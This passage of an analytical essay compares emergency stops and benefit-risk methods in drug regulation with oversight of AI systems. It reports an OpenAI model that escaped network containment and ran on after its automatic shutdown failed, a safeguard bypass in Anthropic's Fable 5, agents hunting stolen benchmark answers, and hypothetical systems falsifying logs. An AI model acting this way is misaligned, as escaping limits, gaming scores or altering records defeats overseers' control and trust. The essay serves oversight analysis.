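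National authorities can already act, but the procedure is slow. The European Commission's *Article 79* explains that, under the Act, an authority first evaluates the system and then gives the operator up to 15 working days to correct any breach. If the operator does not do enough, the authority can provisionally restrict or prohibit the system. For systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office holds most of the power. When a national authority asks the office to examine one of these systems, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. It can order the company to preserve its data, which would at least protect the evidence.

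Article 82 is the closest to Califano's approach, because it lets an authority act on a danger without first proving that anyone broke a rule. The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the Commission power only to "request" measures, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

Perez objects that the AI Act leaves open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when the system may resume. The objections about evidence and resumption are fair, but the first seems overstated, given the powers Article 79 gives national authorities.

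Perez found no American law or order written specifically for AI that gives the government power to stop a system in operation. State laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, and a presidential order of June 2026 expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. A member of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, but Congress had not created any federal power to stop AI systems when Perez wrote in October. To stop one, the government would have to use a power from another field of law.

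### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also tried to measure what happens in practice, using about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Two language models from rival laboratories independently coded each case, following a protocol that Perez had fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 cases that Perez kept for analysis, roughly 80% involved no stop.

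In cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and AI agents, the technical means of stopping them was more often missing. An operator preparing for an emergency should therefore check both the authority and the technical means to stop a system, and for an agent should probably start with the technical means.

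The 80% figure does not mean that people wrongly failed to stop four in five harmful systems. Some harms are over before anyone could intervene, as when someone posts a single faked video. A database of reported harms will also miss many cases where an operator stopped a system before anyone was hurt. Using models from two laboratories guards against one model's quirks, but not against mistakes that both models make.

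The legal half of the study is easier to check. Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments in Perez's survey contained binding requirements about stopping. None fully set out how the organisations involved should coordinate a stop or when the system could start again.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 order against Anthropic was an emergency stop that used a power designed for other purposes. It covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models, and Anthropic disabled both for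 everyone within hours.

The government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, concluded that the order most likely rested on export-control rules, which the government had previously applied to AI almost entirely through controls on chips. An article in War on the Rocks also gives export-control law as the basis.

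The two sides described the danger differently. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or take the model down. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter had given no details, and that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor weaknesses that were already known. The company argued that if a finding like this justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

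Later evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the danger was. The report behind the order came from researchers at Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a weakness, and Anthropic found that every other model it tested could do the same, including much less capable ones. If that is right, suspending Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. However, Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. The government's testers agreed that the model's safeguards were very strong, but that doesn't show whether this bypass was dangerous.

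The Commerce Department's order compares badly with Califano's, whatever the truth about the bypass. Califano's ran to at least 47 pages, so a judge could check his estimates and his reasons for rejecting milder measures. The department sent Anthropic a letter without specifics and gave it no time to move its users to another model. It can be sensible to keep a cyber weakness secret until it is fixed, but the government could have shown Anthropic its evidence in confidence. Anthropic said it had received only a verbal account.

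On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained the new filter, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a common scale to score such bypasses by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. Such a scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about in June. However, it covers misuse by people, and an overseer would need different measures for a model that evades oversight by itself.

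### When the shutdown fails

On 20 September 2026 OpenAI had the authority and the evidence to stop one of its models, but its automatic shutdown did not work. OpenAI was training the model on a task that involved searching for information, and the model was not supposed to have internet access. It got past the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown should have followed, but the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

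An automatic shutdown can make people slower to act, because anyone who believes the system will stop itself has little reason to intervene. People can hesitate even when a stop button is in front of them. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, was caught in the steps, and died ten days later. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing it.

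OpenAI made both kinds of decision. It stopped the run by hand as an emergency measure, then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models, planning to resume once it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, and planned to start a new one with improvements. OpenAI considered the incident less severe than earlier ones. But Kahn points out that it was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had disclosed since it announced tighter security in August. A minor escape can justify a broad suspension when it shows that the last repair was inadequate.

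Operators can prepare for a failed shutdown by testing the shutdown procedure on the running system, requiring someone to confirm that the system has stopped, and giving that person a second, independent way to stop it. Perez recommends being able to stop an agent at several points, for example by cancelling its credentials, removing its tools or cutting off the hardware it runs on. According to Perez, the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no provision for halting a model that is already running.

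The authority to stop a system also has to match how fast the system can do harm. A cabinet secretary could take 94 days to decide about phenformin because the deaths came gradually. An AI agent can break into another company's servers over a weekend, so the person on shift needs the power to stop it without asking anyone. Someone more senior, with time to look at the evidence, can decide later whether to restart it. OpenAI's staff let a test run continue after the alert of 27 June. If every such alert had stopped the run until a senior person cleared it, OpenAI would have lost some hours of testing, and someone with wider responsibility would have had to look at the agents' message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

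## Checking whether the benefit is real

After an emergency stop, the case for bringing a system back usually rests on the good it was doing. But the evidence of that good may have come from logs or reports that the system or its developer falsified, or from staff they deceived. If a hospital learns that its warning system altered its own activity log, it can't go on quoting the log's count of patients rescued, even if nobody has shown that the count is false. The hospital has to find out whether the system could have changed the count unnoticed, and how much evidence of benefit remains without that count.

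### Tracing the evidence

The same test works for a drug and for an AI system:

1. Write down the claimed benefit with a number, a use and a comparison, such as "ten fewer deaths a year on these wards than without the system".
2. List every piece of evidence for it, including informal evidence such as staff opinion.
3. Trace each piece back to the event it describes. Note who recorded it, who stored it, who chose which cases to count and who did the analysis.
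4. Mark each piece that the system or its developer could have changed or selected without leaving a conflicting record somewhere else.
5. Set the marked pieces aside, even if nobody has shown that they are false.
6. Ask whether the remaining evidence would have justified using the system in the first place.

Step 4 is about the opportunity to tamper because successful tampering may leave no proof. Without its last few words, the test would rule out most research on products, because the sellers pay for it. A company may run a drug trial, for example, but hospitals hold the patients' original records, and a patient falsely reported as alive might be listed in a register of deaths.

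The best evidence is independent outcome data, from records that neither the system nor its developer can alter. If there is too little reliable evidence, the benefit is unproven, though it may still have been real.

### Tavneos

Tavneos treats severe ANCA-associated vasculitis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks blood vessels and can destroy the kidneys. Doctors usually treat it with strong immune suppressants plus steroids, which have serious side effects. ChemoCentryx developed Tavneos partly to reduce the need for steroids. The FDA approved it in October 2021 based on a single Phase 3 trial, ADVOCATE, and Amgen bought ChemoCentryx a year later.

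The trial randomly assigned 331 patients to Tavneos or to a course of the steroid prednisone. Everyone also took an established immune suppressant. A committee that did not know which treatment each patient had received judged whether the patient was in remission at week 26 and stayed in remission until week 52. The FDA had told ChemoCentryx in 2016 that it would consider approval only if Tavneos beat the steroid at week 52.

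According to the FDA's *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026), a letter to Amgen dated 27 April, the contractor running the trial locked the database on 5 November 2019 and showed a few ChemoCentryx staff the results by treatment group. Tavneos had not done significantly better than the steroid. The p-value was 0.1025, meaning that if the two treatments were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time. The trial's plan required that figure to be below 5%.

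The staff then picked nine patients for the committee's chair to judge again, six on Tavneos and three on prednisone. Re-judging the three prednisone patients could not have changed the week 52 result, but the staff had already confirmed that reclassifying five of the Tavneos patients would make it significant. The chair reclassified five of the six as being in sustained remission, and the p-value fell to 0.0132. Those five were about 3% of the patients who took Tavneos. ChemoCentryx locked the database a second time and sent the FDA only the second result.

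The chair judged the nine cases without knowing which treatment each patient had received, but the people who chose the cases did know. One of them had classified a Tavneos patient as a non-responder at a meeting in October 2019, before seeing any results, and put the same patient forward for re-judging in November.

The FDA came close to discovering this before approval. In December 2020 its reviewers asked ChemoCentryx when it had first seen results by treatment group. They asked no one else, though the company had a reason to hide the answer, and it replied as if the second lock had been the only one. The truth emerged in an expert's report filed in a shareholder lawsuit in May 2025.

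### Amgen's reply

Amgen (2026) argues in its response to the FDA that the 2019 re-judging corrected real mistakes. Six of the nine patients had taken steroids for reasons that the trial's rules allowed, and the committee had wrongly counted this against them. Another case involved a transcription error. Nobody changed the underlying medical data. Amgen calls it "unfortunate" that the application left out the re-judging but denies that the application contained any untrue statement.

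Even if all nine corrections were right, the result would still be biased. If the committee had made the same number of mistakes in both groups, applying only the corrections that helped Tavneos would create a difference where none existed.

Amgen's stronger evidence is a new review by the Duke Clinical Research Institute, which it hired to judge the trial's main outcomes again without knowing which treatment each patient received. Because the review covers the whole trial, it removes the problem of hand-picked cases. It found Tavneos non-inferior to the steroid at both week 26 and week 52, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. However, it again did not show that Tavneos was better, according to *Tavneos*, Geddes's (2026) summary of the EMA's assessment for the patient group Vasculitis UK.

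The FDA argues that no reanalysis can rescue the trial, because each new attempt is another chance to find an effect that isn't there. When a drug does nothing, a single test at the 5% threshold will wrongly show an effect one time in 20. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Repeated analyses of the same patients overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still rise with each attempt. Amgen's statistician, Robert Gibbons, replies that Duke was not testing an extra hypothesis, and the company says that the FDA has accepted re-judged results for other drugs.

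The FDA's position seems too strict here, because outsiders who re-judge a whole trial blind have much less room to steer the result than staff who pick nine cases. But accepting Duke's work does not help Amgen much, because that work did not show the superiority the FDA had required.

Amgen also says that controlling the disease equally well with far less steroid is valuable in itself. That would be a real benefit of Tavneos if the drug made the lower dose possible. But everyone in the trial also took another immune suppressant, which might have kept both groups in remission. If so, patients could take less steroid without needing Tavneos.

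| Evidence for Tavneos | Could the company have shaped it unnoticed? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Week 52 result in the application | Yes, by choosing which cases to re-judge | Nothing, so set it aside |
| First analysis, November 2019 | Unlikely, because staff had not yet seen the results | No significant advantage over the steroid |
| Duke's re-judging, 2026 | Much less easily | Not much worse than the steroid, but not shown to be better |
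| Treatment guidelines | Indirectly, since they probably relied on the trial | Little that is new |
| Studies of patients treated since approval | Depends on who ran each study | Some support, but without random assignment |

The last step of the test is to ask whether the remaining evidence would have been enough at the start. For Tavneos, it fairly clearly would not have been. The FDA's main review team had recommended against approval before anyone knew about the re-judging. The division director overruled them, partly because of the week 52 result, and the FDA now says he would not have done so if he had known the facts.

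European regulators reached the same conclusion. The EMA's *Tavneos* (2026) reports that its medicines committee found the trial data "incorrect and misleading" and the other evidence insufficient. The European Commission revoked the authorisation on 4 August 2026. The UK regulator, the MHRA (2026), barred new patients from 1 September and intends to revoke the authorisation in March 2027. Canada is removing the drug too. Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)* notes that the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the trial's paper in June.

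The American case is slower. In January the FDA asked Amgen to withdraw Tavneos voluntarily, and Amgen refused. In April the FDA formally proposed withdrawal, citing a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works and untrue statements in the application. Amgen has asked the FDA to drop the proposal or hold a hearing before outside advisers. The FDA was still considering the matter on 31 August, according to Wexler in *UK advocates prepare for potential withdrawal of AAV therapy*.

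None of these regulators had to prove that Tavneos doesn't work. The EMA said only that its benefits were "no longer proven to outweigh its risks", and it had earlier used similar reasoning against generic medicines tested by the contractor Synapse Labs. The missing proof matters because Tavneos can injure the liver. The FDA counted 76 cases of liver injury possibly or probably linked to the drug, including eight deaths.

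### Zolgensma

Zolgensma is a one-time gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The FDA approved it in May 2019 for children under two. Five weeks later its maker, the Novartis subsidiary AveXis, told the FDA that the application contained manipulated data from animal tests. In August the FDA announced that AveXis had known about the problem before the approval, but said the product should stay on sale.

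The false data came from tests in mice, which AveXis used to compare the strength of batches as it developed its manufacturing process. The evidence that the treatment helped children came from separate trials. The main trial treated 21 infants with the severe form of the disease that begins in infancy. When the FDA approved Zolgensma, 19 of them were alive, still in the trial and free of permanent ventilation, and 10 had sat unsupported for at least 30 seconds. Had they not been treated, doctors would have expected none of them ever to sit unsupported and only about a quarter to live past 14 months without permanent ventilation. The infants received the version of the product that AveXis planned to sell, so their results did not depend on the comparison in mice.

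AveXis had sponsored this trial too, but it could not easily have altered the reported outcome, because parents and hospital doctors could see whether a child was alive and sitting up, and the hospitals had their own records. The trial had no untreated group, but the usual course of the disease was so well known, and so bad, that ordinary variation between infants could not plausibly explain the results. Changing five judgements was enough to turn the Tavneos trial from a failure into a success, but no similar change could have produced the ten children who sat up in this trial.

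Once a company has falsified one set of data, its other data should be checked more closely. The FDA inspected AveXis that summer. In March 2020 Novartis said the FDA had closed the inquiry without further regulatory action, so neither the product nor the firm was penalised. The US rule that requires withdrawal for an untrue statement did not apply, because gene therapies are licensed there under a different law from ordinary drugs.

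### AI benefits that outsiders can check

A mathematical proof is about as independent as evidence can be, because a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, gives the same result whoever wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and they should run the checker on a machine that the AI system can't reach. OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture is independent evidence in this sense because outside mathematicians checked it.

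The claim that OpenAI's long-task model speeds up the company's own work is much harder to check. The public evidence is one employee's remark. It may well be accurate, but people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. OpenAI could test this by comparing how long similar projects take with and without the model, using dates that the model can't edit.

A real benefit can also be a weak reason to keep a system running. The Erdős result will stay proved even if OpenAI never runs the model again, so it supports continued use only as evidence of what the model might find next. A hospital warning system is different because its benefit stops when the hospital switches it off.

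| Claimed benefit | Evidence that depends on the system | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| A new theorem | The system's statement that its proof is correct | A proof checker run elsewhere, or outside mathematicians |
| Fewer hospital deaths | The system's count of patients rescued | Deaths among all patients admitted |
| Faster software work | An agent's list of completed tasks | Tests that the agent cannot see or edit, and faults that users report later |
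| Less payment fraud | The system's total of blocked payments | Losses recorded by banks, and complaints from customers whose payments it wrongly blocked |

The evidence in the right-hand column is usually slower and more expensive to collect, which is one reason operators rely on a system's own reports. They don't need to replace every figure in those reports. If a hospital checks a random sample of rescues against patients' charts and finds that most were real, it can partly rely on the system's count again. The hospital must choose the sample itself and use charts that the system does not write.

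### When honest records mislead

A hospital with accurate, independent records can still misjudge a system's benefit if it uses the wrong baseline, which is the level of the outcome before the system arrived. Suppose that 4% of a hospital's patients usually die, but 5% die during one bad winter. The hospital then buys a warning system, and the next year 4% die. The system appears to have cut deaths by a fifth, but the death rate would probably have fallen anyway. The hospital could catch the mistake by looking at several years of earlier data.

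A system can also change who gets counted. For example, a hospital might diagnose 1,000 patients a year with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, of whom 100 die. A new warning system then leads doctors to diagnose another 500 milder cases, of whom five die, as they would have without the system. The death rate among sepsis patients falls from 10% to 7%, although the system has saved nobody. The table therefore uses deaths among all admitted patients, a group that the system's alerts can't enlarge.

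A comparison group consists of similar people who go without the system over the same period. Hospitals often try new tools first on their best-staffed wards, where patients may do better for other reasons. A hospital can avoid this bias by introducing the system ward by ward in random order and comparing the wards that have started with those still waiting. The comparison should also reflect what would replace the system. If nurses would go back to an older warning score, the hospital should compare the new system with that score, not with having no warnings.

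Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing the task it stands for. Once OpenAI's agents went looking for stolen answers to ExploitGym, a high score on it was no longer evidence of skill.

The same thing can happen without any theft. Suppose a hospital judges its warning system by the share of alerts that nurses mark as useful, and the developer trains the system to raise that share. The system could raise its score by alerting nurses only to patients who are obviously getting worse, whom they would have noticed anyway. It would then be less helpful, even though every entry in its log was true. The hospital can guard against this by judging the system on an outcome that the developer did not use in training. It should also keep the system from learning how the check works, since nearly all the agents whose reasoning Wijk and colleagues sorted had shown interest in how their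 scorer worked.

### When success in use can outweigh a tainted file

A seller may answer this by pointing to years of good results. Amgen says more than 8,000 Americans have taken Tavneos and about 3,500 were relying on it in February 2026. It cites studies of patients treated since approval as evidence that the drug helps them reach remission, relapse less often and take less steroid. On this view, regulators are punishing patients for what a few people did to a database in 2019.

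The objection is right that later evidence should count. A regulator that looked only at the original file could withdraw a drug that later research had shown to work. But the EMA reviewed the later evidence for Tavneos and found that it could not replace the trial. Doctors had chosen who received the drug, so those patients may have differed from the others in ways that affected their recovery. The survival of patients on Tavneos is also weak evidence that it works, because they take it alongside other strong drugs and most would be expected to survive without it. Amgen cites estimates that more than 80% of patients die within a year, but those estimates are for patients who receive no treatment.

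Popularity is even weaker evidence. Amgen (2026) reported that Tavneos sales rose 36% in the second quarter, to $150 million, while the FDA's proposal was pending. Doctors and patients clearly value the drug, but much of their confidence may come from the trial, and a patient who recovers while taking several drugs can't tell which one caused the recovery.

Good results in use should outweigh tainted data when the results come from independent records, the comparison is fair, and the effect is too large for chance or patient selection to explain. The results in infants treated with Zolgensma came close to that standard even without a comparison group. A hospital warning system that falsified its log could also meet it. If the hospital had introduced the system ward by ward in random order, and deaths had fallen on each ward soon after it started, that fall would still be good evidence of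 a benefit.

Operators should start collecting such evidence before they need it. When the FDA approved Tavneos, it required a follow-up study, mainly to examine the drug's safety but also to measure how well the drug worked. As of the company's latest annual report, the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. If the study had finished, regulators might have had an independent measure of the drug's benefit by the time the first trial lost credibility.

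A suspension can also help measure the benefit by showing what happens without the system, but a short one reveals little. If a hospital normally has about 20 deaths a month, chance alone will often move the figure by four or five. A system that prevents two deaths a month could be well worth having, but one month without it would not be enough to distinguish two extra deaths from chance variation. The hospital would need to pool data with other hospitals or compare much longer periods. Until then, it should report the benefit as a range that includes zero.

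## Weighing benefits against risks

After estimating how much good a system does, an overseer still has to compare that good with the harm. Drug regulators have several methods for this, from giving written reasons to calculating a single score. All of them depend on reasonably trustworthy figures, which the overseer may not have if the system has evaded its safeguards.

### Written reasons and effects tables

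The FDA uses the least numerical method. Its reviewers fill in a grid whose rows cover the disease, the treatments already available, the new drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. They write the evidence and uncertainties for each row in one column and their conclusions in the next, then combine everything into an overall judgement. They also consider whether the patients most likely to be harmed are the ones most likely to benefit.

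The grid makes reviewers look at the alternatives before they judge the drug. But two reviewers can agree on every row and still reach opposite verdicts, because the grid doesn't specify how much each row counts.

The European Medicines Agency's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2012) proposed an effects table, which lists numbers for a drug's effects without combining them into a total. Each row covers one effect that could change the decision and gives the best and worst values that could realistically occur, the results for the drug and its comparator, and any remaining doubts. In the project's illustrative table for the lupus drug Benlysta, 53% of patients on the higher dose improved by a set amount, compared with 41% on placebo. Serious infections affected 5.2% of each group.

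One row of that table contained the project team's judgement instead of data. Benlysta might in theory cause tumours or rare infections, including PML, the brain disease that had led to the suspension of another drug, natalizumab. On a scale where higher scores meant less danger, the team gave placebo 100 points, the lower dose 90 and the higher dose 0. The team thought a full numerical model would be most useful for difficult or contentious drugs.

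### Numbers needed to treat and to harm

The number needed to treat is how many patients must take a drug for one to benefit who otherwise would not have. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between patients who take the drug and those who don't. The number needed to harm is the same calculation for an injury.

The diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) illustrates both. *Wave 2 Case Study Report* (Phillips, Amzal and colleagues, 2013) uses figures from a trial of about 4,400 patients, half of whom added rosiglitazone to older drugs. Serious eye or kidney damage affected 2.7% of patients who added it and 3.5% of the others, so the number needed to treat is 1/0.008, or 125. Heart failure affected 3.69% of patients who added it and 1.89% of the others, so the number needed to harm is 1/0.018, or about 56.

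These numbers are easy to explain to a patient, but they depend on how long people take the drug and what they would take instead. *Number needed to harm in the post-marketing safety evaluation* compared rosiglitazone with pioglitazone, a closely related drug. Observational studies suggested one extra heart attack for every 69 patients on rosiglitazone (95% confidence interval 32 to 379).

The two numbers also can't determine how many cases of heart failure are worth accepting to prevent one case of kidney failure. PROTECT, a European research consortium coordinated by the EMA, tested such simple measures and found them generally inadequate for weighing benefits against risks, according to its *Summary of Key Points*.

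### Multi-criteria decision analysis

Multi-criteria decision analysis, or MCDA, gives each option a single score:

V = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(cᵢ), summed over all n criteria

Here cᵢ is the measured result on criterion i, such as the percentage of patients who develop heart failure. The function vᵢ turns that result into a score from 0 (the worst realistic value) to 100 (the best). The weight wᵢ is the criterion's share of the total, and the weights add up to 1.

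In swing weighting, people compare how important it is to move each outcome from its worst value to its best. Simply asking them how important heart failure is does not produce a usable weight, because the answer depends on how much heart failure they have in mind. *The application of multi-criteria decision analysis* covers 22 benefit-risk studies, 18 of which used swing weighting.

Phillips and colleagues tried swing weighting on rosiglitazone at two meetings in 2012, with researchers and drug company staff acting as regulators. For each swing the group asked, "How big is the difference and how much do you care about it?" It gave a weight of 100 to cutting deaths from causes other than heart disease from 4% to 0%, and 80 to the same cut in heart failure. It weighted the benefits against each other likewise, then compared the largest benefit swing with the largest harm swing to put all the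 weights in the same unit. A computer then rescaled the weights to total 100. When the group later widened the scales for deaths from 2% to 4%, it had to revise the weights.

The table shows the resulting model. The last column gives the points that patients gain or lose by adding rosiglitazone to older drugs.

| Effect | Worst to best | Weight (%) | With rosiglitazone | Older drugs alone | Points |
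|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from heart disease or stroke | 4% to 0% | 16.7 | 2.70% | 3.19% | +2.0 |
| Other deaths | 4% to 0% | 16.7 | 2.97% | 3.86% | +3.7 |
| Heart failure | 4% to 0% | 13.4 | 3.69% | 1.89% | −6.0 |
| Bone fractures | 9% to 0% | 13.4 | 8.33% | 5.30% | −4.5 |
| Serious eye or kidney damage | 20% to 0% | 8.8 | 2.70% | 3.50% | +0.4 |
| Bladder cancer | 1% to 0% | 8.4 | 0.27% | 0.22% | −0.4 |
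| Non-fatal heart attack | 5% to 0% | 5.9 | 3.33% | 3.01% | −0.4 |
| Weight change | +10 kg to −5 kg | 5.9 | +3.8 kg | 0 kg | −1.5 |
| Non-fatal stroke | 5% to 0% | 5.0 | 1.94% | 2.83% | +0.9 |
| Swelling of the retina | 2% to 0% | 5.0 | 1.27% | 0.23% | −2.6 |
| Change in blood sugar measure | 10-point range | 0.9 | −1.18 | +0.06 | −0.1 |

On the heart failure scale, 3.69% scores 7.75 and 1.89% scores 52.75. Multiplying the difference of 45 by 0.134 gives the 6 points in the table. Overall, the older drugs alone scored 43 and the combination scored 35.

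The published table's scales for fractures and retinal swelling are too narrow for the data. The ranges shown here come from the group's discussion and reproduce the published totals. The group also seems to have scored blood sugar backwards, counting a larger fall as worse. This barely matters because the group gave blood sugar very little weight, regarding it as only a stand-in for patients' health.

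Fewer patients died with rosiglitazone, although chance could easily explain some of the difference. The trial recorded 60 deaths from heart disease or stroke with the drug and 71 without it. The drug's overall result was worse mainly because of heart failure and fractures. Changing the weight given to heart failure alone would not have reversed that result, and other deaths would have needed 40% of the total weight to reverse it.

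The researchers then replaced the averages with probability distributions drawn from 22 trials and ran 100,000 simulations. According to PROTECT's *Which methodologies were tested?*, the older drugs alone had a 99.8% chance of being the better choice. That figure accounts for chance variation in the trial results, but not for the possibility that somebody left injuries out of the records.

### Two decisions on rosiglitazone

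The drug rosiglitazone went on sale in the United States in 1999 and in the EU in 2000. In 2007, an analysis of many trials strengthened fears that it harmed the heart. On 23 September 2010, the FDA restricted the drug, while the European Medicines Agency (2010) recommended suspending it.

Janet Woodcock, the FDA's top drug reviewer, wrote that the evidence of this risk was "not robust or consistent", but that several kinds of data raised concern and no reliable evidence refuted that concern. Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve* reports that she saw no such risk with pioglitazone. The FDA's outside advisers had voted 20 to 12 to keep rosiglitazone on sale, and ten of those 20 wanted limits on its use. Under the new rules, new patients could take rosiglitazone only if they couldn't take pioglitazone or it didn't control their blood sugar.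 The roughly 600,000 Americans already using rosiglitazone could continue if they acknowledged the risk, according to The Hospitalist.

European regulators had fewer measures left to try because they already allowed only a narrow use of the drug. Associated Press' *US restricts, EU bans controversial diabetes pill* (2010) reports that the European side stressed this difference. The Belgian medicines regulator, AFMPS (2010), explained that recent studies had confirmed the heart risk despite those limits. The suspension was to last until convincing data identified a group of patients for whom the drug's benefits outweighed its risks.

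The agencies differed mainly over what to do while the evidence remained uncertain. The FDA did not think the evidence was strong enough to remove the drug, but the EMA wanted evidence that some patients were still better off with it.

In November 2013 the FDA lifted its restrictions because new safety data showed no increase in heart attacks. The new data support Woodcock's doubts about the earlier evidence, but they do not show that the European suspension was wrong. Most of the gap in the MCDA model comes from other harms, and heart attacks account for only 0.4 points of it. PROTECT reran the model after the FDA's announcement and still preferred the older drugs alone. It said it had changed the figures for heart attacks, but the figures it gave were for heart failure, so the rerun was probably a tougher test than intended.

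The regulators may also have lacked some of the evidence, and no choice of weights can make up for missing studies. *Baucus Applauds FDA Avandia Decision* (Mulhauser and Shields, 2010) reports that a Senate inquiry had found documents suggesting that the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, failed to publish studies.

### The FDA's guidance on useful devices in breach

The FDA's *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (2016) is the closest medical precedent for handling a useful AI system that has broken its rules. This non-binding guidance helps FDA staff choose between measures such as a recall, a formal warning and an informal meeting when a device is faulty or its maker has broken the rules.

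The 2016 guidance still appears to be in force, as the FDA's website listed it as final in August 2026. A transcript on the Innolitics website labels it obsolete and names a 2019 guidance as its replacement, but the 2019 guidance is about approving new devices, which the 2016 guidance expressly excludes.

FDA staff first assess the type, size, likelihood and duration of the benefit, and how much patients value it. They also consider benefits to doctors and carers, and whether another treatment could meet the same need.

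They then assess the risk by sorting harm into deaths and serious injuries, lesser injuries, and faults that have hurt nobody, and by estimating how likely the harm is, how many faulty devices are in use and how long people have been exposed to them. For diagnostic tests, they consider the consequences of false results. They also look at risks to doctors and carers, and at how much risk patients will accept.

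The guidance then lists nine factors that are neither simply benefits nor simply risks. Each has a counterpart for AI.

| Factor | What FDA staff ask | What to ask about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | How good is the evidence? | Which figures could the system or its developer have changed? |
| Mitigation | Can a repair, new label or training reduce the harm? | Would added checks work without the system's cooperation? |
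| Detectability | Can anyone spot the fault before using the device? | Would anyone notice a failure in time to stop it? |
| Failure mode | What caused the fault? | Is the cause in the settings, the surrounding software or the model? |
| Scope | Do similar devices share the risk? | Do other versions or products share it? |
| Patient impact | Are patients better off with or without the device? | Are users better off, and are outsiders? |
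| Preference for availability | Do patients want access, and do they understand the risk? | Do the people who bear the risk accept it? |
| Nature of the violation | Was it systemic? | Did it occur in one run or across many? |
| Compliance history | Has the firm had the same problem in the past two, five or ten years? | Has the developer already claimed to have fixed this? |

Optional worksheets turn these factors into questions. The benefit and risk worksheets compare what the maker expected during design and testing with what is known now, so staff can see what has changed. The last worksheet covers the nine additional factors. The worksheets have no scores, so staff must decide by judgement. According to the FDA's *Final Guidance on Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk* (2017), a webinar for the industry, a firm with a good record of finding and fixing problems may get more cooperative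 treatment.

If a device has a high benefit, little risk and no good alternative, the FDA is more likely to leave it in use while the maker fixes the fault. If the benefit is low and the risk high, the FDA is more likely to limit access. The guidance offers no general rule for the case where an overseer most needs help, a device with both high benefit and high risk.

Three of the guidance's simplified examples involve a firm whose system for catching problems was itself defective:

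- **A drug delivery system.** The maker lacked a well-functioning process for correcting faults, but the device could stop a dose that would do harm, which no rival could. The FDA granted an exception to its manufacturing rules. In return, the firm had to fix the violations by a set date, contact every user every 90 days and report each quarter.
- **A spinal implant.** The maker had not checked whether two complaints needed to be reported. Patients strongly preferred the implant, and the firm had a clean history and had begun to correct the problem. The FDA held a meeting with it.
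- **A cosmetic device.** The maker had a backlog of unexamined complaints, had been told about similar failings before, and did not reply to the inspectors. Patients had good alternatives. The FDA sent a formal warning and investigated further.

The FDA was strictest with the least useful product, though that firm had also behaved worst. In the implant example, staff were partly reassured because the FDA's database of reports showed no deaths or serious injuries. Manufacturers supply many of those reports, so a firm that neglects complaints can make its device look safer. But staff also knew that neither unchecked complaint involved a serious injury and that the firm's test data were within specification.

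### Whether lost oversight is a harm or a reason for doubt

An overseer could account for evasion by including lost oversight as a criterion in a multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) model. The overseer would then have to state how much oversight is worth relative to benefits such as lives saved, and others could challenge the figure. The overseer might deduct one point for a missing log entry and 20 for a disabled shutdown mechanism, so that a minor lapse would not outweigh a large benefit.

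The weakness of this approach is that no row can lower a system's score by more than its weight. If lost oversight has a weight of 10, a system that leads its alternative by 12 points on the other rows will stay in use even if nobody can see what it is doing. Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov (2022) warn in *A comparison of various aggregation functions in multi-criteria decision analysis* that a simple weighted sum can recommend a treatment with very low benefits or very high risks. This happens because a good score on one criterion can make up for a terrible score on another.

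Evasion can also make the other rows wrong. Suppose an AI agent handles refunds for a company, and its log shows two serious errors a month. The agent could edit the log, and reviewers think it contains between a fifth of the errors and all of them, so the true number is between two and ten. If the agent's 12-point lead assumed two errors, deducting points for lost oversight does not correct that assumption.

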